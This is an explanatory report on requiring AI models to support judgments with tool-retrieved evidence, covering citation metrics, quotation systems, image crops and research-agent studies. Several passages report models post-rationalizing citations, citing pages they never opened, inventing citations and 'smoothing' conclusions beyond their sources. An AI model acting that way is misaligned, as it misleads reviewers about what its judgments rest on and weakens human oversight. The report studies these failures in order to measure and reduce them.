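# Requiring AI models to back their judgments with tool-retrieved evidence that people can check

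## What counts as checkable evidence for a model's judgment

An AI system that judges something, for example which of two answers is correct, can give its verdict alone or attach material that a person can inspect, such as a page of a document, a database record, an enlarged piece of an image, or a number computed by a program. Some developers build systems that fetch such material with tools, which are outside programs (a search engine, an image cropper, a code interpreter) that the model calls by writing a structured request. A reviewer can then compare the verdict with something other than the model's own explanation. How useful the evidence is depends on whether it supports the judgment, whether the model used it to reach the judgment, and whether it helps a person catch errors. A system can do well on one of these and badly on the others.

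*ARM-Thinker* (Ding, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example with two judge models, which score or compare the outputs of other models and can take in images as well as text. Each receives a long document, a question about a zip code and two candidate answers, 89104 and 89706. The first judge calls no tool, although the example is labelled "Tools are provided". It quotes a street address in Las Vegas and picks 89104, which is wrong. The second judge, which Ding and colleagues trained and also named ARM-Thinker, calls a page-search tool, gets back pages 7, 5, 10, 14 and 13, finds 89706 on page 5 and picks the right answer.

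When the process works, a question leads to a tool call, returned evidence, a citation, a judgment and sometimes a human check. The model only writes the tool call; separate software carries it out. ARM-Thinker's search tool takes a document name and a search phrase, compares a numerical encoding of the phrase with stored encodings of the pages, and returns up to five pages, which the model sees side by side as one image. Returned evidence is whatever the tool sends back, including error messages. The citation identifies the part that is supposed to support the judgment, in this example page 5 and not the other four. The saved calls, returns and citations together form the judgment's evidence trail. Each step can fail independently. The search can miss the page, the model can misread it or cite a different one, and the reviewer can choose not to open it.

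### Why an overseer might ask for it

Such evidence is attractive mostly because it reduces the work of checking. Ding and colleagues drew their document questions from *MMLONGBENCH-DOC*, which contains 135 PDF files that average 47.5 pages and about 21,000 tokens (words or fragments of words). Someone looking for the zip code without help might have to leaf through much of such a file, but a reader given the verdict "89706, see page 5" has only one page to read.

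A citation saves the reviewer less work when it points to a longer passage. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, by Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, surveyed 134 papers on systems that link generated text to evidence. Citations pointed to a whole document in 43% of the studies, to a paragraph in 40%, and to a sentence in only 12%. A reviewer given a citation to a 47-page file still has to do nearly all the checking. The saving also depends on the kind of claim. A reviewer can confirm from one page that a document gives a certain zip code, but has to read the whole document to confirm that it gives no other.

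### Relevance, support, causal faithfulness and completeness

"Good evidence" covers at least four properties, and most of the confusion in this field comes from taking one of them for another.

- Relevance: the returned evidence contains the object or fact that the question asks about.
- Support: the cited evidence, read on its own, gives good reason to accept the claim.
- Causal faithfulness: the cited evidence influenced the judgment, so that changing the evidence could change the judgment.
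- Completeness: the cited evidence covers every claim that the judgment rests on, and omits nothing the system found that tells against it.

Evidence can be relevant to a judgment, or cause it, without supporting it, as two invented variants of the zip code case show. In the first, the judge retrieves page 5, misreads the line and cites the page for 89104. The page is relevant and may well have produced the judgment, but it does not support it. In the second, page 7 lists a different agency in the same town, also with the zip code 89706, and the judge takes the number from there. The answer is correct and matches the digits on the page. Causal faithfulness holds, because changing page 7 would have changed the judgment. But the page does not support the answer, because it gives the other agency's address.

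*From Evidence to Action* (2026) illustrates this with a refund. Looking up one charge on an account establishes nothing about another charge, even if both show the same amount. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) adds that evidence with the right entity and the right numbers may still not be enough to support a claim. A report that an account exceeded its limit needs the account's value, the limit, and their units and timing, and a text can contain both figures without establishing which is larger.

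In another variant, the judge learned the correct zip code in training but still runs the search, receives page 5 and cites it. The page is relevant and supports the verdict, but the citation is not causally faithful, because the judge would have given the same verdict if the page had shown a different number instead of 89706.

Completeness is the hardest of the four to check from a citation, as the real case may illustrate. The Las Vegas address that the mistaken judge quoted, 2501 E. Sahara Avenue, also appears in Diminished Value of Georgia's *Nevada Insurance Commissioner Complaint Information*, a third-party web page with instructions for complaining to the Nevada Division of Insurance. It gives two mailing addresses, one in Carson City with the zip code 89706 and the Las Vegas one with 89104. Page 5 of the test document may or may not reproduce the same text. If it does, both zip codes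 are on the page, and the right answer depends on which office the question names. Quoting only the Carson City line would support 89706 but omit the address that might lead someone to answer 89104.

The same addresses show that a source can fully support a claim without the claim being true. The Nevada Division of Insurance's *Consumer Complaint Form* lists a Las Vegas office on West Sahara Avenue with the zip code 89102. If a system gave the zip code as 89104 and cited the third-party instructions, its source would fully support the answer, but a letter sent there could still go to the wrong building. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) note in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that an answer can be wrong while its citation is correct, because the cited document contains false information.

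A reviewer can assess relevance and support by reading page 5. To assess completeness, they also need to read other pages, or at least the rest of what the search returned. No amount of reading will let them assess causal faithfulness. *From Evidence to Action* notes that the record of an agent's steps shows what information the agent had and what it did, but not what the model internally relied on.

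### Answers that come before their evidence

The variant in which the judge already has the zip code is a case of post-rationalization, which means reaching an answer first and attaching evidence to it afterwards. Wallat and colleagues explain it with the question of Germany's capital. One retrieved document states that the capital is Berlin, and another mentions Berlin's night-life. A model that learned the answer in training may look for a passage containing "Berlin" and cite either document. Citing the night-life document reveals the post-rationalization, but if the model cites the first document, its output is identical to that of a model that took the answer from that document.

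How likely this is depends partly on the system's design. The most common design is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software splits a library into short passages, searches for the ones that best match the user's question, and adds them to the model's input with the question. The model then writes its answer from them. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) used passages of roughly 100 tokens and gave the model five per question. Schreieder and colleagues point out that standard RAG does not produce citations. The developer has to add them, often by instructing the model to end each sentence with a passage number. Such a citation may reflect what the model used, but this isn't guaranteed.

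Other systems write the answer first, then search for sources to support it. Wallat and colleagues call the resulting citations unfaithful by design, since a document retrieved after the answer is written cannot have influenced it (unless the system then revises the answer, as some do). Of the 126 approaches that draw on outside sources, Schreieder and colleagues put 18% in this group.

If page 5 really does say 89706, how the model got there arguably doesn't matter for that one claim, because a reader who opens the page and sees the number has good reason to accept it. The case for causal faithfulness rests on claims that nobody checks, or that few people can check. Wallat and colleagues are thinking of law and medicine, where the documents are complex enough that judging whether they support a claim takes expertise. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes a medical system that recalls a drug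 interaction from its training data and then finds a document that happens to agree. A reviewer who samples a few such citations and finds them sound could wrongly conclude that the system works from its documents. When a document contradicts its training data, the system may still follow the training data.

Causal faithfulness is also hard to establish. A judge might read 89706 on page 5 and also have the number in memory, with either source enough to produce the verdict. Altering the page would then leave the verdict unchanged, even though the page played a part. Wallat and colleagues allow for this. When the relevant information is altered, they expect a model that cites faithfully either to change its statement or to reach the same statement by another route, such as its memory. From the outside, the second outcome looks the same as ignoring the page. *How Do LLMs Cite?* concludes that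 inputs and outputs alone cannot reveal whether a model used a document, and that researchers have to examine its internal computation. That seems right for a single unchanged verdict. But an intervention, a test that deliberately changes the evidence to see whether the answer changes, can still give strong evidence of influence when the answer does change.

### Returned evidence and written explanations

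Many models already explain their answers, but a fluent explanation of why 89706 is correct is weaker evidence than page 5, because the model wrote the explanation itself. Several studies that *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026) cites have found that such explanations may not reflect how the model reached its decision. Page 5 existed before the model saw the question, so if the model misdescribes it, a reviewer can open the file and find the error.

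Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeV*, trained a model to answer questions about pictures by running image-processing code. They first had a judge model assess the trained model's code and written thoughts, but found this brittle and expensive. They then asked the judge a narrower question that is easier to verify, which was whether the code's output, such as a cropped image, gave any useful evidence. The judge saw only that output and the question about the picture.

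The contrast is limited, though, because the model writes the search phrase that brought up page 5 and chooses which of the five returned pages to cite, even though it does not write the page itself. Wallat and colleagues therefore treat a citation that a model generates along with its answer as a kind of self-explanation, open to the same doubts as any other. So even when the tool's output confirms the content of the evidence, the claim that this evidence led to the judgment is still the model's own.

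### The word "faithful"

Researchers use "faithful" for nearly all of these properties. In work on summaries, it usually means support. *Averaging Bias* (2026) instructs its automatic evaluator to count a sentence as faithful only if the source document directly supports or trivially implies every factual claim in it. *Replayable Financial Agents* similarly defines a faithfulness score as the share of an output's checkable claims that the retained evidence supports. Hou and colleagues, who work with images, use the word for relevance. They call tool use faithful when a crop contains the object that the question is about. The "tool faithfulness ratio" in *FaithEyes* (2026) is also about whether crops are on target and helpful.

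*Learning to Seek Evidence* (2025) uses the causal sense, requiring that the cited evidence contribute to the final decision. Wallat and colleagues combine two senses. They call a citation faithful only if it points to a document that the system retrieved, and that document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. By that definition, the judge that copied its zip code from the wrong agency's entry is unfaithful, even though the entry caused its answer. Khan and Bhuyan distinguish another use, in which a model's written reasoning is faithful if it agrees with the searches the model ran and the answer it gave, even if it credits the wrong passage.

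A high "faithfulness" score therefore means little unless readers know what the researchers measured. In this report, "causal faithfulness" means only that the evidence influenced the judgment. The report uses "support" where a paper's "faithful" means that the evidence backs the claim, and "relevance" where it means that the evidence shows the right object.

### How training rewards enter

Developers use reinforcement learning to teach many of these systems to call tools. Each complete attempt at a question, called a rollout, includes the model's reasoning, its tool calls, what the tools returned and its final answer. A program or a judge model gives the rollout a numerical score, called the reward, and training adjusts the model to make high-reward rollouts more likely.

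GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used training method, has the model attempt the same question several times and compares the attempts. In the version that Hou and colleagues use, the baseline *b* is the average reward of the *K* attempts, (*R*₁ + … + *R*ₖ)/*K*, and the advantage of attempt *i* is its reward minus the baseline, *R*ᵢ − *b*. Training makes the steps of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

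Suppose a judge tries the zip code question four times under an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer. Choosing 89706 earns 1 and choosing 89104 earns 0. Two attempts succeed, so the average is 0.5 and each success has an advantage of +0.5. One of the successful attempts opened page 5, while the other guessed without calling a tool. Both get the same credit, which the method spreads over every step of the attempt, so training strengthens the guess as much as the reading. Over many questions, guessing between two answers succeeds only half the time, so training still somewhat favors looking things up. It no longer does when the model can answer from memory or from hints in the wording.

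A process reward also scores intermediate steps, for example by checking whether a returned page contains the zip code in question. It would distinguish the attempt that opened page 5 from the guess. But a judge that opened page 5 and then answered from memory would earn the same reward for a relevant page as the attempt that read its answer off the page.

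## Quotes and retrieved records

AI systems mostly cite text as evidence. Schreieder and colleagues found that 96% of the studies they surveyed cited text, but only 13% aimed to quote it. A verbatim quote is easier to check than a page number because the supporting lines appear next to the claim.

### GopherCite

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, an early system that backed its answers with quotes. The AI company DeepMind built it from Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. GopherCite sent the user's question unchanged to Google Search and took the top results. It then wrote many candidate answers, up to 64 in the main tests, each based on text from one of the pages. Each candidate consisted of a claim, the page's title and a quote from the page. When the model wrote a quote, the software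 allowed only words that continued an exact passage of the page, so the model could choose a misleading quote but could not invent one. A reward model, a judge model whose scores are also used in training, then scored the candidates, and the user saw the highest-scoring one.

DeepMind's announcement, *GopherCite* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), compares Gopher's and GopherCite's answers to a question about how many times Lake Placid has hosted the Winter Olympics. Gopher listed 1932, 1936 and 1980, although no Games took place there in 1936. GopherCite answered "two" and quoted a Wikipedia passage that gives 1932 and 1980.

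Menick and colleagues first had Gopher write tens of thousands of answers with quotes. Paid raters picked out the good ones, and the team used about 5,000 of these to teach the model the format. Raters then compared answers in pairs. They marked an answer as plausible if it was a reasonable, on-topic reply, and as supported if the quote was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They also chose the answer they preferred. The team trained the reward model on 33,242 such pairs to predict the raters' choices. Like the raters, it received the quote but not the rest of the page. The team then used the reward model's scores to rank candidate answers and to train the answering model by reinforcement learning.

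The reward model also let the system abstain. If the best candidate scored below a fixed threshold, GopherCite replied "I don't know".

Raters found the best version's answers both plausible and supported for 80% of factual questions that people had typed into Google, and for 67% of questions from a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations. When the system declined the 30% of questions on which its candidate answers scored worst, the figures rose above 90% and 80%. The test sets had only 115 and 121 questions, so the figures for the full sets are uncertain by six or seven percentage points either way. Human annotators' reference answers got 83.5% on the factual questions, too close to 80% to show a difference. Much of the quality came from ranking the candidates, since the same model's first answer to a factual question passed only 50% of the time.

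Menick and colleagues warn that a supported claim can still be false. They tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite people to repeat myths and fictions. Raters judged 59% of the answers plausible and supported, but only 22% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the system answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered that they burn them, and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

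Better raters would fix only part of this. A false answer can quote the slogan "Red Bull gives you wings", while a true answer has nothing to quote if no web page states that Red Bull does not make people grow wings. Similarly, to show that no US president was ever an AI researcher, a system would have to list the occupation of every president. A single quote can also be selective, for example if it reports a study that later researchers failed to replicate. GopherCite wrote its answer before its quote, and the team did not try to ensure that the quote showed why the model gave the answer.

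Exact quotation is still difficult for small models. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, compared three ways of getting quotes from open models with 8 and 12 billion parameters. They scored each quote from 0 to 100 on how closely it matched a reference passage. On questions about Wikipedia passages, the smaller model scored 12.8 when the prompt only asked for verbatim quotes. Restricting its output to exact text, as GopherCite did, raised the score to 55.1. The score was 61.9 when the researchers let the model quote loosely and then substituted the most similar passage from the document it had named. On biomedical questions, that last method scored only 24.2 for the passage, against 49.3 for naming the right document. Document order also mattered, with 82% of the biomedical citations going to the first two of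 five documents.

### Citation recall and precision

Human raters are slow and expensive, so researchers now usually use automatic scoring to measure whether sources support the claims that cite them. The most common measures are citation recall and citation precision. Schreieder and colleagues found each in 33 studies. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) gave the standard definitions as part of a test suite called ALCE.

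Their method splits an answer into statements, normally one per sentence, and collects the passages that each statement cites. An entailment model then outputs 1 if the passages imply the statement, and 0 otherwise. φ(*P*, *s*) is the model's output for a statement *s* and the text *P* of one or more passages, and *C* is the set of all passages that *s* cites.

- The citation recall of *s* is 1 if *C* is not empty and φ(*C*, *s*) = 1. Otherwise it is 0.
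- A citation *c* is irrelevant if φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1. In words, the passage does not support the statement alone, and the other passages support it without help.
- The citation precision of *c* is 1 if *s* has a recall of 1 and *c* is not irrelevant. Otherwise it is 0.

The answer's recall is the average over its statements, and its precision is the average over its citations. A hypothetical answer about the Nevada Division of Insurance, with four claims and five citations, illustrates this.

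| Claim | Cited passages | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Carson City office has the zip code 89706. | A gives the office's full address. | 1 | A: 1 |
| The division has offices in Carson City and Las Vegas. | B mentions only the Carson City office, C only the Las Vegas one. | 1 | B: 1, C: 1 |
| The Las Vegas office is on West Sahara Avenue. | D gives the street address. E explains what an insurance complaint is. | 1 | D: 1, E: 0 |
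| The division replies within ten days. | None | 0 | No citation to score |

Recall is 3/4 (0.75) and precision is 4/5 (0.80). Passages B and C both count toward precision because each supports a different half of the claim about two offices. Passage E doesn't count because D alone supports the claim they are cited for. The uncited claim lowers recall but doesn't affect precision.

Now suppose that passage C lists both offices. C supports the whole sentence and B still supports half of it, so removing B changes nothing. B therefore counts as irrelevant under the rule, and precision falls to 3/5, although a careful writer might well cite B. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method overlooks partial support. *ALiiCE* (2024) shows the same error in an answer from ALCE's data and avoids it by splitting sentences into smaller claims. "There is an office in Carson City" then becomes a separate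 claim, which B supports.

Other researchers use the same names for different rules. *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), an entry in a contest to write fact-checking articles, gives a cited sentence a precision of 1 only if every page it cites is necessary. The original example would score 2/3 under that rule, because the third sentence cites passage E unnecessarily. Gao and colleagues deliberately allow redundant sources, since people often cite several for an important claim. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) is more lenient. Its judge model checks only whether a passage supports some key points of the statement, so B would pass in either version. Precision figures from different papers are therefore comparable only if the rules match.

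A useless answer can also easily get a high score. Gao and colleagues note that a system could score almost perfectly by copying out the top search result and citing it, so they measure correctness and fluency separately.

### Entailment models and judge models

Both measures depend on the method used to judge whether a passage supports a claim. Gao and colleagues used an entailment model with 11 billion parameters. *ALiiCE* points out that several cited passages joined together can exceed such a model's input limit. Researchers have since begun to replace entailment models with general language models, which *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) describes as potentially more accurate and flexible judges.

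Judge models agree with people fairly well. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a judge model and human annotators sorted 50 sentences from AI research reports into categories such as "hallucination" and "insufficient citations". The model matched the final human label for 76% of them. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.62 between the model and the final labels and 0.71 between pairs of annotators. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.82 between its judge model and an expert on Chinese legal research reports. The judge checks whether a cited law or case exists, whether the report represents it accurately and whether it applies to the point at issue. The last check matters because a report can quote a real statute correctly and still apply it to a case the statute does not cover.

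Adding more judge models does not necessarily help. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) finds that they apply different thresholds for how much backing counts as support. Averaging their verdicts or taking a majority vote only blends those thresholds. Researchers still need human-labeled examples to know whether the result is too strict or too lenient.

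### Citing while writing and citing afterwards

A developer can have the model produce citations as it writes, or let it finish a draft and add them in a second pass. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods of each kind on four datasets. Nearly all of the methods used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model by current standards.

Their most elaborate method of citing while writing has the model reason step by step about the evidence. Their most elaborate method of citing afterward has the model write a draft, then repeatedly search for sources, attach citations and check them. In the table, coverage is the share of the dataset's reference citations that appear in the response. Correctness combines precision and recall against the same list of citations, so a good source missing from that list earns no credit.

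| Dataset | Coverage, during / after | Correctness, during / after | Seconds per item, during / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (general questions) | 37% / 75% | 21% / 42% | 17.2 / 6.1 |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 65% / 78% | 12% / 12% | 17.5 / 9.7 |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 97% / 99% | 27% / 26% | 9.6 / 6.6 |
| FEVER (fact verification) | 27% / 74% | 94% / 77% | 3.4 / 2.4 |

Adding citations after writing usually found more of the reference sources. Citing while writing had its clearest advantage on FEVER, where it gave few citations but they were nearly always right. Two library staff rated 100 responses for each combination of method and dataset. The cited sources supported every claim in 78% of the responses with citations added afterwards and 69% of those with citations added during writing. Some citations were invented or pointed outside the collection; these appeared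 in 37% of the responses cited afterwards and 41% of those cited during writing. Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations afterwards for most high-stakes uses, and citing while writing where precision matters most, such as strict claim verification.

The evidence for that advice is mixed. The speed advantage applies to the particular methods in the table, but with plain retrieval, citing afterwards was slower on three of the four datasets. The paper also defines coverage and recall in nearly the same words, yet the drafting method's recall on ALCE was 32% and its coverage was 75%. Saxena and colleagues conclude that retrieval drives citation quality, but the highest correctness score on ALCE, 88%, came from a method that added citations afterwards without retrieval. The best method with retrieval scored 42%.

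Gao and colleagues had found the opposite for a cruder method. When ChatGPT was given five retrieved passages before answering, citation recall on one set of questions was 74%. When it answered without them and software then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence, recall was 27%, although the answers were almost as accurate. Adding citations afterwards can therefore mean either a single search for a similar passage or repeated searches with checks, and the checks may matter more than the timing.

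### Good answers with incomplete citations

Low citation recall can mean that the answer is wrong, so no source could support it, or that the answer is right but the system failed to cite the evidence for it. In *Citation Failure in LLMs*, Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) call the first case response failure and the second citation failure, and they built a benchmark, CiteControl, to separate them.

In their example, the model must say when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It receives several documents, including document 2, which identifies Kinshasa as the capital, and document 4, which reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. Answering "1960" is a response failure, whatever the model cites. Answering "28 March 2004" and citing documents 2 and 4 is a success. Citing documents 3 and 4 for the same date is a citation failure, because neither shows that Kinshasa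 is the capital. A reader should discard the wrong date, but needs only one more document to confirm the right one.

CiteControl uses questions with known answers and known supporting documents, usually mixed with distracting documents to make 20 in total. It therefore does not need an automatic judge to decide whether the cited documents support an answer. Buchmann and Gurevych cite work in which the accuracy of such judges fell to about 50% in complex cases. Their main measure, filtered recall, is the share of the necessary documents that a model cites, counting only the questions it answered correctly.

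Buchmann and Gurevych tested 18 models. Nearly all models with at least 3 billion parameters scored above 95% when one document was enough, but scores fell when the answer depended on a chain of facts. GPT-5.2, the strongest model tested, scored 100% on both single-document datasets but 87% on MuSiQue, whose questions require two to four linked documents. The 87% excludes questions that GPT-5.2 answered incorrectly. Including them would lower the score to 80%, but that figure would reflect wrong answers as well as citation errors.

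Models usually cited the document that contained the answer's exact words and were more likely to leave out the earlier documents in the chain of evidence. They also tended to cite too few documents overall. A reviewer could easily miss these omissions, because the one document they open does contain the answer.

### Working links and unsupported claims

CiteControl gives each model a fixed set of documents, but research agents search the live web, often dozens of times, and write long reports with links. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, May 2026), a study from the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, tested 14 models as research agents on questions from two public benchmarks.

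The evaluation starts with a parser, a program that doesn't use a language model. It standardizes the report's spacing and removes blocks of code, whose brackets could be mistaken for citations. It then turns the report into a tree of headings, paragraphs and links, finds citations in several formats, and merges duplicate web addresses. Finally, it splits the text into sentences and pairs each one with its citations. A citation at the end of a passage also applies to the uncited sentences before it.

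Software then fetches each cited page, and each sentence is scored 0 or 1 on three measures for every page it cites. "Link Works" is 1 if the page loads. "Relevant Content" is 1 if a judge model finds that the page is on the same topic as the sentence. For "Fact Check", a judge model compares the sentence's facts, numbers and dates with the page. The score is 1 if the page supports or is consistent with them, and 0 if it contradicts them, omits them or leaves the matter uncertain. The team calibrated this judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand.

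| Model | Fact Check | Relevant Content | Link Works | Produced a cited report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 95.7% | 98.7% | 90.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.9% | 91.1% | 98.9% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.8% | 92.3% | 98.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.7% | 89.8% | 99.2% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.2% | 83.9% | 97.2% | 93.3% |
| Codex | 54.1% | 91.9% | 96.9% | 100.0% |
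| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.8% | 88.3% | 98.9% | 96.7% |
| Pixtral Large | 51.4% | 64.9% | 100.0% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.5% | 80.7% | 94.1% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.7% | 93.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.2% | 82.9% | 94.7% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 38.9% | 87.4% | 99.3% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34.3% | 60.6% | 80.8% | 30.0% |
| OSS-120B | 24.4% | 68.7% | 83.9% | 40.0% |

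Among the 11 proprietary models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but factual support ranged from 39% to 77%. A reader who finds that a linked page is on the right subject has therefore learned little about whether the page supports the sentence.

The exact percentages may be unreliable. Because the judge compares each sentence with one page at a time, the claim about two Nevada offices would fail against both B and C, although together they support it. Applying a citation to earlier sentences can also result in checking claims against a page that the model didn't cite for them. The sample size is also unclear. The paper reports 130 questions in total, but rates such as 83.3% and 96.7% are impossible with 130 attempts per model and are consistent with 30.

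Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls for two models. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout, while Fact Check scores fell.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

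The paper reports this as an average drop of "approximately 42%", meaning percentage points. GPT-5.4 lost 61.9 points and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 22.1, for an average of 42.0. In relative terms, the losses were 79% and 28%, or about 53% on average. The average also doesn't show that Claude's score declined gradually, while GPT-5.4's fell sharply between 2 and 10 calls, changed much less between 10 and 100, and fell sharply again at 150.

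Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, meaning that a model confuses sources more often when it has more of them to combine. That is plausible, but longer searches may also produce longer reports with more detailed claims, which are harder to support.

Hirsch and colleagues looked for where such errors arise. They studied three open-source research systems in which several models, called agents, search, take notes and pass them on. Agents that summarized one document at a time made mistakes in only 0.9% to 14.9% of sampled sentences. In one system, AI-Q, 85% of the errors in final reports came from the agent that assembled the report. In about 31% of that agent's errors, nothing in its input supported the claim. The rest were citation mistakes, such as dropping a source. Telling this agent to avoid uncited information and giving it original excerpts instead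 of another agent's notes raised citation recall by 5 percentage points.

### Conclusions that overstate their sources

Agents sometimes cite pages they never opened. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) examined the search records of two recent models and found that GPT-5.6 Luna had opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%. Luna worked mostly from search-result excerpts with a median length of 585 characters, which may leave out qualifications further down the page.

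Singha Roy and colleagues call a conclusion "smoothed" if some of the evidence supports it but the evidence as a whole supports only a weaker or narrower claim. Citation recall can miss this fault. One report, for example, stated that a method "fundamentally resolves" a problem, but according to the report's sources, the method only reduces it. To find such cases, one model searches all of a report's cited documents for support for a conclusion, and another searches them for limits and counterevidence. A judge model then rates the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5.

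On one benchmark, 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions scored 3 or more, the level that Singha Roy and colleagues consider materially misleading. The figure was about 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These rates depend on a strict judge, and a human annotator agreed with only 62% of its flags at that level.

Giving the models the full source documents and instructions to match each claim to its evidence reduced materially smoothed conclusions much more than either change alone. With both, Luna's share of these conclusions fell from 29% to 12%, and Sonnet 5's fell from 61% to 25%. The improved reports often kept the same main conclusion and added the conditions under which it held.

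## Crops, measurements and other computed evidence

When a system judges images, which have no sentences to quote, it can show a reviewer an enlarged region, called a crop, or a number that a program computed from the pixels. A reviewer can check a quote by searching the page for it, but to check a crop or a measurement such as "21 mm", they first have to know which part of which image it came from.

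### How a crop-and-zoom call works

Models often receive large images in reduced form. *Giving Claude a Zoom Tool for Reading Fine Image Detail* (Yasser and Abrams, 2025), a programming notebook that builds a crop tool, explains how this works for Claude, a model family from the AI company Anthropic. Claude processes an image in patches of 28 by 28 pixels. Its high-resolution versions accept at most 4,784 patches and 2,576 pixels on a side. Software shrinks any larger image, including its small details, before the model receives it.

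Suppose a street photograph is 7,728 by 4,368 pixels, and the software reduces it to 2,576 by 1,456, a third of its width and height. A house number that was 30 pixels tall is now 10, well under half a patch. If the model needs to read the number, a crop call works as follows.

1. The model writes a tool call with two opposite corners of a rectangle, for example (1000, 500) and (1322, 682), measured in pixels on the reduced copy.
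2. The tool multiplies these coordinates by three and cuts the matching rectangle out of the original photograph. The piece is 966 by 546 pixels.
3. The tool enlarges the piece to 2,576 by 1,456 pixels and returns it, with a line of text that states which region it shows.

The house number is now 80 pixels tall. Cropping from the original image restored the detail that shrinking it had removed. Enlarging the crop added no detail, but it spread the digits over several patches.

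Enlarging part of an image can help even when Claude receives the whole image at full size, as it does with the notebook's small demonstration chart. Two of the chart's lines are about 8 pixels apart at a point close to where they cross. Claude Fable 5 named the wrong line as the higher one in 36 of 40 runs without the tool, but was right in all 40 runs with it. In the run printed in the notebook, the model's last crop was 50 pixels square. At the tool's full enlargement, an 8-pixel gap in a crop that size widens to about 300 pixels.

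The conversion in step 2 is easy to get wrong. If a developer forgets it, the tool cuts the rectangle at (1000, 500) from the original, much nearer the top left corner than the region the model selected. The crop is still part of the photograph, so a reviewer may not notice the error unless the display marks the crop's position on the whole image.

### How much crops help

Yasser and Abrams chose that chart question to suit Fable 5, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 answered it correctly in only one of ten attempts with the tool. Their broader test used Chartography, a benchmark from the data company Surge AI with 100 questions about dense real-world charts. In July 2026 they put each question to both models with and without the tool, and a judge model graded the answers. The table shows their results alongside those from *SIEVES* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026), which compared models with and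 without crops on photographs. V* contains questions about small objects in high-resolution photographs, and VizWiz contains questions blind people asked about pictures they took.

| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy without crops | Accuracy with crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chartography | Claude Fable 5 | 29% | 73% |
| Chartography | Claude Sonnet 5 | 13% | 44% |
| V* | o3 | 71.8% | 85.9% |
| V* | Gemini 3 Pro | 86.4% | 94.3% |
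| V* | Pixel-Reasoner | 79.6% | 80.5% |
| VizWiz | o3 | 45.8% | 46.9% |
| VizWiz | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.1% | 43.6% |

The gain on Chartography is very large, but magnification may not explain all of it, because the models could work through several rounds with the tool and gave only a single reply without it. The average cost per question rose with the tool from $0.08 to $0.95 for Fable 5 and from $0.02 to $0.64 for Sonnet 5. Crops made almost no difference on VizWiz, perhaps because enlarging a blurred or badly framed photograph does not fix it.

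Small open models trained specifically to crop gain little accuracy from cropping. In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three of them: DeepEyes, Pixel-Reasoner, and Hou and colleagues' CodeV. All three called their tools on more than 94% of questions, but the tools raised accuracy by at most 3.0 percentage points and sometimes lowered it. Scale, an AI data company, saw a similar pattern in 2025 models on its benchmark VisualToolBench, whose images are often rotated or badly framed. o3 made 16,116 tool calls and did worse than GPT-5, which made 10,212. Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better without tools. A crop in the evidence trail is therefore weak evidence that the model needed a closer look.

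### Numbers computed from an image

Many questions call for a count, a length or an area as evidence. A program usually gets these by segmentation, which means deciding whether each pixel belongs to the object. The selected pixels form a mask. The number of masks gives the count, the number of pixels in a mask gives the area, and the longest straight line across the mask gives the length. The tools in *Visual Harness Scales General VLMs to Medical Images* (2026) also return brightness statistics for a region and descriptions of an object's shape.

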